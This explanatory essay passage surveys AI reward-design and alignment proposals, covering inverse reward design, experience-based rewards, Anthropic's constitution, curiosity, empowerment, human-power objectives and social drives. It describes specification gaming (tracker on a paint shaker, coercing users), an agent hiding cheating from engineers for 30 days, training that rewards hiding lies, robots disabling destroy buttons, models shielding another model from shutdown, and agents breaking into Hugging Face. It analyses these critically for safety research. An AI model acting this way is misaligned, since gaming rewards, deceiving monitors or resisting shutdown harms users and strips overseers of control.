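Suppose the designer tested the kitchen robot only on dry floors and gave wet floors a weight of 0 because she never thought of them. Weights of −10 and +10 would have produced the same behaviour in her tests, so if the robot had no earlier reason to prefer one of the three weights, it considers them equally likely. It must choose between a short route through a puddle, worth 5 before counting the puddle, and a detour worth 3. The three weights average to 0, so a robot that uses the average drives through the puddle, just as it would if it were certain the weight was 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have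 the robot judge each route by the plausible reward function that scores it lowest. The short route then scores −5, and the robot takes the detour.

They tested this in a grid world called Lavaland, where the designer had trained a robot on grass and dirt and then sent it to maps that were 5 per cent lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove into the lava, and the new method made this much rarer. The method also helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about lava, with one mistaking it for the target. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had to label every square as grass, dirt or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The new method faced a harder inference, because it had to find a reward on the raw sensor readings that matched behaviour planned from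 the labels, and also work out how uncertain that reward was.

A robot that avoids puddles because they are unfamiliar would also avoid a neighbour's gift of groceries if it had never seen one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to improving the method. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate reward function for each environment and treats them all as evidence of one intention, so she doesn't need to find a single function that works everywhere. But the true reward, or something close to it, must still be among the candidates the robot considers, or the robot will have the same problem as Carey's faulty cook.

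### Rewards built from measured signals

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) argue that agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions over months or years. They object to rewards based on "human prejudgement", where an expert rates an action before anyone has seen its effects, because an agent trained this way can't discover strategies that the expert underrates. They would instead use grounded rewards, which come from measurements of the world, such as exam results, energy consumption or a user's report that a cake was tasty.

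No single measurement captures everything a user wants, so they propose a neural network that chooses and combines them. It takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and produces one number as the reward. For a user who asks to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user's feedback then adjusts the network. In simplified form, with x for each measurement and w for its weight, the two levels are:

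lower level: the agent chooses actions to maximise w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

upper level: the network chooses the weights w to maximise the user's satisfaction with the result

Suppose the reward starts at 1 point for each thousand steps and 1 for each hour of sleep. A day with 12,000 steps and 6 hours of sleep scores 18, and a day with 8,000 steps and 8 hours scores 16, so the agent recommends a walk before dawn. The user complains of being tired, and the network raises the weight on sleep to 3. The scores become 30 and 32, so the agent lets the user sleep. A few complaints can therefore redirect a lot of learning that needs no human input.

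Silver and Sutton see a safety benefit in rewards that can change in response to people's concerns. An agent told to make paperclips could notice people's concern and have its reward changed long before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and change them when someone exploits them, but they don't claim it guarantees perfect alignment. They also accept that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

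### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, describes how a very capable agent could maximise such a reward. It could raise its fitness reward by forcing the user to exercise endlessly under threat of death, and by preventing anyone from turning it off. If a wearable tracker counts steps, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. It could also drug the user to increase their hours of sleep. These are cases of specification gaming, and adding the user's feedback to the reward gives the agent one more measurement to manipulate.

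He doesn't think the upper level solves this. Even if the network can set a hundred different weights, choosing skilfully among them doesn't help if every combination would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible. He calls the set of options a "100-dimensional snake pit". His claim that every combination is dangerous rests on a few examples and a challenge to readers to write down a safe one. It also depends on the agent having enough power to coerce people. For example, a fitness app that can only send messages would gain nothing from planning to imprison anyone.

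Engineers now train an agent, watch it, turn it off if it misbehaves, change the reward or the environment, and try again. This works well, and Byrnes expects it to keep working for some time. His main argument is that it fails once an agent can predict that its programmers will step in, because the agent can then plan around them, as people pack a lunch when the cafeteria might be closed.

For example, suppose honest coaching earns the fitness agent 5 points a day, shaking the tracker earns 10, and the agent plans 100 days ahead. If it cheats on the first day and the user then stops the cheating, it earns 10 + 99 × 5 = 505. If it coaches honestly for 30 days, until it has found a way to keep the user from noticing, and then cheats, it earns 30 × 5 + 70 × 10 = 850. An engineer who watches it for the first month will see nothing wrong. Clumsier agents would get caught, but Byrnes expects developers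 to train away such warning signs and assume they have solved the problem.

A CIRL robot would have less reason to manipulate feedback, because it treats praise as evidence of what the user values, and praise given under threat isn't evidence of that. In Silver and Sutton's design, the upper level maximises satisfaction itself, so forced praise counts as much as sincere praise if the network can't tell them apart. But the CIRL robot also has to recognise coerced praise, so this advantage depends on its having an accurate model of people.

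### Whether good values could form first

One commenter on the post suggested that AI researchers might reasonably reply that, while an agent's values are forming, it will be too weak to force good feedback out of people without also getting bad feedback. It would therefore learn that coercion is wrong, and wouldn't want to coerce anyone by the time it could. But the commenter thought it more likely that the agent's critic would learn a complicated stand-in for the reward, and that this stand-in would fail in unfamiliar situations.

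Byrnes answered that a chess program may learn early that losing its queen is bad, but a good one still discovers queen sacrifices later. An agent able to run a company or do original science would have to keep exploring in the same way. People also invented ice cream and video games long after their innate rewards had evolved.

A chess program, though, can try sacrifices in millions of harmless games, while an agent that already disliked coercion might never try it, just as people refuse an addictive drug. Byrnes accepts that his argument doesn't cover experiences an agent deliberately avoids or actions that nobody can undo. The commenter also expected an agent to eventually become coherent enough to prevent its own values from changing. Any mistakes in its early values could then last too, because the agent would resist the corrections that Silver and Sutton rely on for safety. The reply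 therefore works only if the early feedback gets the important values right.

Another commenter hoped that companies would have to solve specification gaming anyway, because agents that fake their results are useless. Byrnes replied that a user could hold a reward button and press it only after checking the result, for instance by confirming that the money is in the bank. The resulting agent would be very profitable but would still try to seize the button once it could.

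### Broad aims in written principles

Byrnes doesn't apply all of this to language models, which learn much of their behaviour by imitating human writing, although he thinks reinforcement learning is making them somewhat more ruthless. Their developers can also describe what they want in ordinary language. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic distinguishes giving a model clear rules and decision procedures from cultivating good values and judgment. Rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but they can produce bad results in unforeseen situations. Anthropic mostly chose judgment and explains its reasons to the model, but it kept some absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. According to The Decoder, the earlier constitution was basically a list of principles.

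Suppose a woman tells the model that her father has died and asks for help writing the eulogy, which her therapist suggested she write herself. A rule-based document might require the model to recommend professional help whenever a user mentions distress, even though she already has a therapist. A tester could quickly confirm that the model had followed the rule. Under Anthropic's approach, the model would consider what she needs and probably help with the eulogy. The same freedom could lead it to miss signs that another grieving user was in danger, when the rule would have directed that user to professional help. It therefore makes sense to keep firm rules for cases where a mistake would be disastrous and exceptions are rare.

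A document like this also determines whose wishes count. In an article described in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany praises the constitution's level of detail. He also notes that Anthropic's interests generally take precedence over those of users and of the businesses that build on the model.

The constitution shapes the model through training. It is not an objective function, and no program computes a score from it while the model works. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses it to produce synthetic training data and to rank the model's responses. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes three steps: training on synthetic documents that fit the constitution, training on good answers to difficult questions, and reinforcement learning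 in varied environments. Each step reduced the model's misbehavior in unfamiliar tests designed to elicit it.

Independent researchers have measured how closely models follow these documents. They split Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable rules, had an AI tester try to make each model break them over several turns, and did the same with OpenAI's Model Spec. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* gives these violation rates:

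| Document | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | 15.0% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 2.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | 11.7% (GPT-4o) | 3.6% (GPT-5.2) |

The figures in the two rows aren't directly comparable because the rules and the AI tester differed. The study also can't separate the effect of training on each document from general improvements in training, or from models behaving better because they recognise a test. Some failures come from the documents themselves. Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say* (2026) points out that a model instructed to lie must break either the rule against dishonesty or the rule about following instructions. It also reports that Claude still sometimes used made-up data.

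Anthropic's own evaluation, described in *Constitutional Adherence*, partly isolates the constitution's effect. An investigator model concentrates on 40 areas where the constitution prescribes something different from what any well-behaved model would do. It scores the answers on 15 dimensions from −3 to +3, with 0 for competent but unremarkable behaviour. A high score is therefore better evidence that the tested model learned from the constitution in particular.

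Low violation rates in tests like these may not carry over to long tasks where breaking a rule seems the only way to succeed. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model than the one that scored 3.6 per cent, were among the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

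## Built-in drives meant to make an agent safe

An agent can learn people's wishes wrongly, and written principles can fail on a long, difficult task. Some people have instead looked for one general drive that would keep an agent safe whatever sub-goals followed from it. Proposals include curiosity, a drive to keep people powerful, and social feelings like those of humans. Such a drive must be something a machine can compute, stay safe when a strong optimiser pursues it, and leave the agent useful work to do.

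### Curiosity as a final goal

In July 2023, Elon Musk said that his new company, xAI, would aim for a "maximally curious" AI. Fortune (2023) reported that he thought a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity", and probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids combined. He preferred this to programming morality into a machine, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

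The blogger Scott Alexander (2023) answered in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity rarely benefits the flies. A curious machine might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or make half of humanity miserable to compare them with the other half. It might also lose interest, as scientists did after building colonies of contented rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, they went back to less pleasant experiments. The machine might not even need to keep people around to study them, if scanning and simulating them took fewer resources.

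The learning-progress reward, which an agent receives for improving its predictions, has this problem on a small scale. If the kitchen robot is 99 per cent sure that the family will have toast for breakfast, watching them eat it teaches the robot almost nothing and brings almost no reward. If the robot hides the bread, it might give their reaction a probability of 0.05 before seeing it and 0.4 after learning from it, for a reward of ln(0.4/0.05), or about 2.1. The robot therefore gets more reward from upsetting a settled household than from leaving it alone. Under Musk's argument, a machine has some reason to keep people in existence while it can still learn from them, but no reason to keep them free or happy.

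Curiosity can at least be computed, but each formula for it rewards interest in different things. Alexander points out that by some mathematical definitions random noise is more complex than a human being, so an agent might prefer noise to people, much as a simpler agent prefers a television showing static. Another agent might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and could do this most easily by emptying the solar system. During training, either agent might uncover Mayan cities and send probes to Neptune, and so look just as curious as its designers had hoped.

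Alexander also doubted that a maximally curious machine would be much help with office work, so developers would get less practice correcting it on everyday tasks before it became powerful. An owner can tell an obedient machine to be curious and later to stop, but a machine whose only goal is curiosity has no reason to obey. He did not object to making understanding the universe one goal among several, and acknowledged that Musk's plan might be a first draft.

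### Measuring what a person can do

A robot could instead try to keep people's options open. Researchers call one measure of those options empowerment: the most information that a person's actions could carry about their future states. In symbols:

empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

Here s is the present state, A is the person's action or sequence of actions, and S′ is the resulting state. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The maximum is over every way of choosing actions, p(a), so options count even if the person never uses them. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the person could bring about. A woman in the middle of the kitchen who can step in four directions or stay put has log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If the robot blocks one of those directions,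 she has four options left, or 2 bits. If the floor is so slippery that she ends up somewhere random whatever she does, she has 0 bits.

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed this measure as a substitute for Isaac Asimov's fictional rules, which tell robots to protect people, obey them and protect themselves. A robot can't follow a rule against harm unless it understands the word, and even human lawyers argue over what counts as harm. Salge and Polani therefore gave the robot three quantities to keep high:

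- The person's own empowerment falls if she is injured, trapped or obstructed, so raising it should protect her.
- The robot's empowerment drops to zero if it breaks, so raising it makes the robot look after itself.
- The information that her actions carry about what the robot later senses is high when she can influence the robot, so raising it should keep the robot within her reach and make it respond to her predictably.

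In one simulation, a laser beam blocked a person's way but couldn't hurt the robot. The person's empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam, so a robot that maximised the person's empowerment would go there without any rule about lasers. The robot had this incentive only while the person was close enough to walk through the gap.

Computing empowerment gets much harder as the number of possible actions and the time horizon grow. The robot also has to recognise people and needs a model of what they can sense and do. With a short horizon, it might stop someone falling into a pit but would place no value on a law that restricts people now to prevent environmental damage later. Salge and Polani treated these drives as secondary to a robot's main task and didn't claim that they amount to a complete ethics.

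### A panel of useless switches

A strong optimiser could raise a person's empowerment without helping her. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person who has one of four goals and three steps to act. A robot can either unlock the way to the goals, or block them all and let her play with a panel of seven switches unrelated to any goal.

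With the panel, she can flip one of the seven switches or do nothing at each of the three steps, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the robot's help, she can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or never, which makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised her empowerment would therefore give her the panel.

Measuring how much the results reveal about what she wanted doesn't solve this. If the robot brought coffee whenever she tried to get tea, and tea whenever she tried to get coffee, an observer could work out what she wanted, but she would never get it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that guarantees have to start from whether people can attain their goals, though they don't consider any of their measures a safe objective by itself.

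### Human power as an objective

Heitzig, who also worked on agents that aim for a range instead of a maximum, had already designed a measure based on attainment. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, have the robot consider many goals a person might have, without guessing which she does have. For each goal, it estimates the chance V that she would reach it if she tried. With their usual settings, her power in bits is:

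W = log₂(V₁² + V₂² + V₃² + …)

If she can have either of two dishes for certain, W is log₂(1 + 1), or 1 bit. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, each deciding between a different pair of dishes, her best chance of getting each of the four dishes is 1/2, and W is log₂(4 × ¼), or 0. Empowerment would be 1 bit in both cases. Squaring the chances gives the robot a reason to make her options reliable as well as numerous. The switch panel is also worthless by this measure, because she can't reach any of her four goals with it.

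To combine several people, the robot adds up a penalty that is largest for those with the least power:

total penalty = 2^(−ξW₁) + 2^(−ξW₂) + …

Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1 to protect a person's last choice between two options. Taking that choice away lowers the person's W from 1 bit to 0 and adds ½ to the total, which the robot tries to minimize. Another person who starts with 1 bit contributes only ½ to the total, so no gain to that person alone can make up for the loss. But if two others each go from 1 bit to 3, the total falls from 1.5 to 1.25, and the robot would take away the first person's last choice. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) gives the general limit: the last choice is safe against gains to as many as 2^ξ − 1 others who start with 1 bit each. For a city of a million people, ξ would have to be about 20.

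The robot adds up penalties over time, giving later ones less weight. It then maximises softly, which means it favours actions with lower expected penalties but doesn't always choose the lowest. In the experiment, if one action has twice the expected penalty of another, the robot is 32 times less likely to choose it. Optimisation is limited in this way because the measure of power will almost certainly miss something important. But this gives little protection against a large mistake. If the measure wrongly gives a harmful action half the penalty of the only alternative, the robot will take the harmful action 97 per cent of the time.

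One test of the idea used a small grid world with a robot and a simulated person behind a locked door. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. It found these sub-goals itself, as steps towards letting the person reach more of the grid. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour in a world small enough for the robot to keep a table of values.

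### What a power-raising robot would do about its off switch

The measure also gives the robot reasons to take orders. A person can reach more goals if she knows how the robot will respond, so the robot gains by committing to labelled buttons or spoken commands. It also gains by checking orders. In one of the 2026 paper's examples, a person makes a mistake one time in ten, and delays slightly reduce the value of success. Under the paper's formula, her score for getting what she meant is about 0.89 if the robot obeys at once and 0.96 if it asks her to confirm. Asking a second time would lower the score a little, so the robot asks once.

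Heitzig and Potham considered a robot that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. Under most settings, it disables the destroy button because being destroyed would permanently end its help. It leaves the pause button working unless it predicts that people will press the buttons too often or estimates that its help is too valuable to interrupt. A robot that overestimates its own usefulness would therefore be harder to stop. In the off-switch game, by contrast, an uncertain robot treats an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it is making a mistake.

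Heitzig and Potham list other unwelcome possibilities. The robot might mislead people about each other's intentions if the false beliefs helped them cooperate. It might do research that it shares with everyone but only it can understand, and so gain more power than the people it serves. They say it isn't clear that such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they raise total human power as measured. That reply holds only if the measure is right, but the design uses soft maximisation because the measure is probably wrong. They do ask for independent attempts to break the approach, and warn that a robot could learn a convenient but false model of people. They left algorithms for large worlds to a later paper.

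### Helping one person at another's expense

Most research on empowerment involves one assistant and one person. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander whom the assistant wasn't trying to help. They generated 400 layouts of a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes, and trained assistants either to raise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then checked whether the bystander had less influence over the next three steps than with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence:

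| What the assistant could do | Raising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes beside it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes beside it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

None of the assistants had a reason to harm anyone. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left the bystander shut in a corner because the user never needed to go there. The assistants that inferred goals froze the bystander whenever it moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated its movements as interference, whereas the empowerment calculation already assumed the bystander would move randomly.

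The percentages measure how often the bystander lost influence, not how much it lost. They still suggest that the choice of objective matters more when the assistant is more capable, because the gap between the two objectives was small for the weaker assistants and very large for the one that could freeze people.

The obvious remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the objective. In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues tried this joint objective in 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. It raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Heitzig and Potham's total also includes everyone. Both approaches require the robot to model what each affected person can do. A kitchen robot that blocks the corridor with deliveries, for example, would need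 to know that the neighbour uses a wheelchair. Somebody also has to decide how much each person counts.

### Empowerment in language-model assistants

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies empowerment to a programming assistant, which is trained to complete code only as far as it can confidently predict what the user will type next. This leaves the real decisions to the programmer. In a double-blind study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to an alternative that made more suggestions.

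The test was small, with eighteen people and two coding problems, and the result depends on a modest idea of help, in which an assistant that "completes the obvious and no more" saves typing but doesn't take over a project. Under a strict reading of empowerment, a robot that plans a family's weekly meals at their request counts as disempowering them, because it makes choices they could have made themselves. Heitzig and Potham's robot avoids this problem by including having somebody else plan the meals among the goals that people should be able to reach.

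Empowerment can also conflict with what users like. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of how people use AI assistants, found that some conversations could disempower the user. It warns that training assistants for short-term satisfaction may accidentally encourage this. A user may enjoy letting an assistant make every decision for her and become less able to make decisions herself. Designers who want an agent to care about people's approval therefore have to specify what kind of approval they mean.

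### Punishing lies or punishing getting caught

Byrnes, who criticised LeCun's intrinsic cost and Silver and Sutton's rewards, also has his own research programme. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025), he complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically devotes a few paragraphs to what the reward should be and the rest to how to maximise it. Yet the reward is a small piece of code with large effects. For example, reversing one sign in the reward for a board-game program would train it to lose.

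His main example is a penalty for lying. A program can apply the penalty only when something detects the lie, so it really penalizes getting caught. Suppose the kitchen robot gains 1 point by blaming the cat for a broken plate and loses 10 if the family finds out. If they find out 20 per cent of the time, lying is worth 1 − 2 = −1 on average, which is worse than the 0 points for honesty. If the robot learns to hide the evidence and they find out only 5 per cent of the time, lying is worth 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. Training can therefore raise the robot's average score from −1 to 0 by making it honest, but can raise it to +0.5 by making it better at hiding its lies.

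Byrnes calls such rewards "behaviorist" because they depend only on what an agent does and what results. He argues that they will eventually produce agents that act obediently while looking for chances to misbehave unseen. Better detectors would raise the chance of discovery, but a capable agent would have a reason to learn to evade them. The alternative is a reward that also depends on what the agent is thinking, meaning the patterns active in its world model. Curiosity already works this way, because it depends on the agent's predictions. Byrnes believes human sympathy also works this way.

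### How sympathy and approval might work

In Byrnes's account of sympathy, the brain has simple built-in detectors that respond to faces, voices and touch. When they detect a person, another part of the brain learns which of our thoughts go with that person's feelings. When nobody is there, this part stops learning but still responds to our thoughts, so thinking about a friend in pain hurts even when we can't see or hear them.

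He compares this to fear of spiders. Evolution could supply a detector for a spider in view, but not for the knowledge that one is somewhere in the room. Closing our eyes doesn't help, because the reward also responds to the thought of the spider. If it responded only to the sight, we would learn to close our eyes and relax. A robot built on this principle couldn't escape the penalty for someone's pain just by leaving the room, though a robot with a simpler version of LeCun's empathy term might.

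The sympathy detector must stop learning while a friend is absent. *Social drives 1*, another of Byrnes's essays, explains that the brain unlearns desires that stop predicting reward. Without the pause, the detector would learn that nothing bad follows from the friend's imagined pain, and it would gradually stop responding. This is one example of the selective pause in learning that Byrnes suggests to keep an agent from fitting its motives too closely to its reward.

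Byrnes thinks a related drive rewards people for approval, including approval they only imagine. Someone who picks up litter on an empty street may enjoy the thought of a friend seeing it. He guesses that many people get a small reward like this thousands of times a day, and that this produces what we call pride. In the kitchen example, a robot with such a drive would dislike blaming the cat even if nobody could ever find out, because it would dislike the thought of the family knowing.

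### Human kindness as evidence

As in his critique of LeCun, Byrnes takes human kindness as evidence that suitable rewards exist, since he thinks the brain learns from built-in rewards. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* adds that if people can bring about a good future, machines sufficiently like people probably can too, and if people can't, we are in trouble whatever we build.

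This is better evidence than any thought experiment about curiosity or power, because billions of people have these drives. It doesn't show that the drives would be enough in a machine, because people also grow up among others who correct them and can rarely do much damage alone. Byrnes contrasted the years of engineering behind self-driving cars with how quickly a person learns to drive, and a commenter on his proposal attributed the difference mostly to evolution, years of everyday experience, and roads designed for human drivers. Kindness may similarly depend on much more than the reward. Byrnes also acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain runs on reinforcement learning at all, partly because they define the term differently.

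Human kindness doesn't extend equally to everyone, either. One reader pointed out that we don't care whether birds approve of our lunch, and wondered whether a machine would care any more about our approval. Byrnes has similarly worried that an AI might feel compassion for other AIs but none for humans. The seven models that protected another model from shutdown may not have felt anything, but their behavior shows that a tendency to help others can work against the people in charge.

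### No working design

Social drives would probably leave an agent able to do more useful work than the other two proposals, since people who have them also run companies and make scientific discoveries. But nobody can yet compute such a reward. Byrnes says that no one knows the right reward function, and that his account of the brain needs far more experimental data, including maps of its wiring. He also has strong concerns that a reward for approval won't work in a very capable machine, though he has no proof that it can't.

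As with LeCun's empathy terms, engineers would have to find the patterns in the robot's world model that represent a person in pain, and the robot could also learn to fool a detector for those patterns. If the robot's reward depends on what it thinks about the family, training will favour whatever thoughts earn more reward, including ways of thinking about a broken plate that don't set off the detector.

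Another commenter suggested searching for good rewards automatically by testing many of them in simulated societies of agents. Byrnes agreed that setting the strengths of the drives would take experiments, because people at either extreme of most human drives run into serious trouble. But, as with Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward, a search helps only if some of the candidates are good, and he thinks researchers still need new theory to find a set that contains good ones. A reward that worked in simulation could also fail in the real world, where the agent would meet different people and have different opportunities.

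Byrnes writes about future agents that learn mainly by reinforcement, which he considers much harder to align than today's language models. A third commenter thought the programme should also cover language models, since developers now train them with rewards that another model assigns based on a written constitution. The commenter believed that most alignment research on language models examines the effects of the few reward schemes already in use, and that very little tests others.
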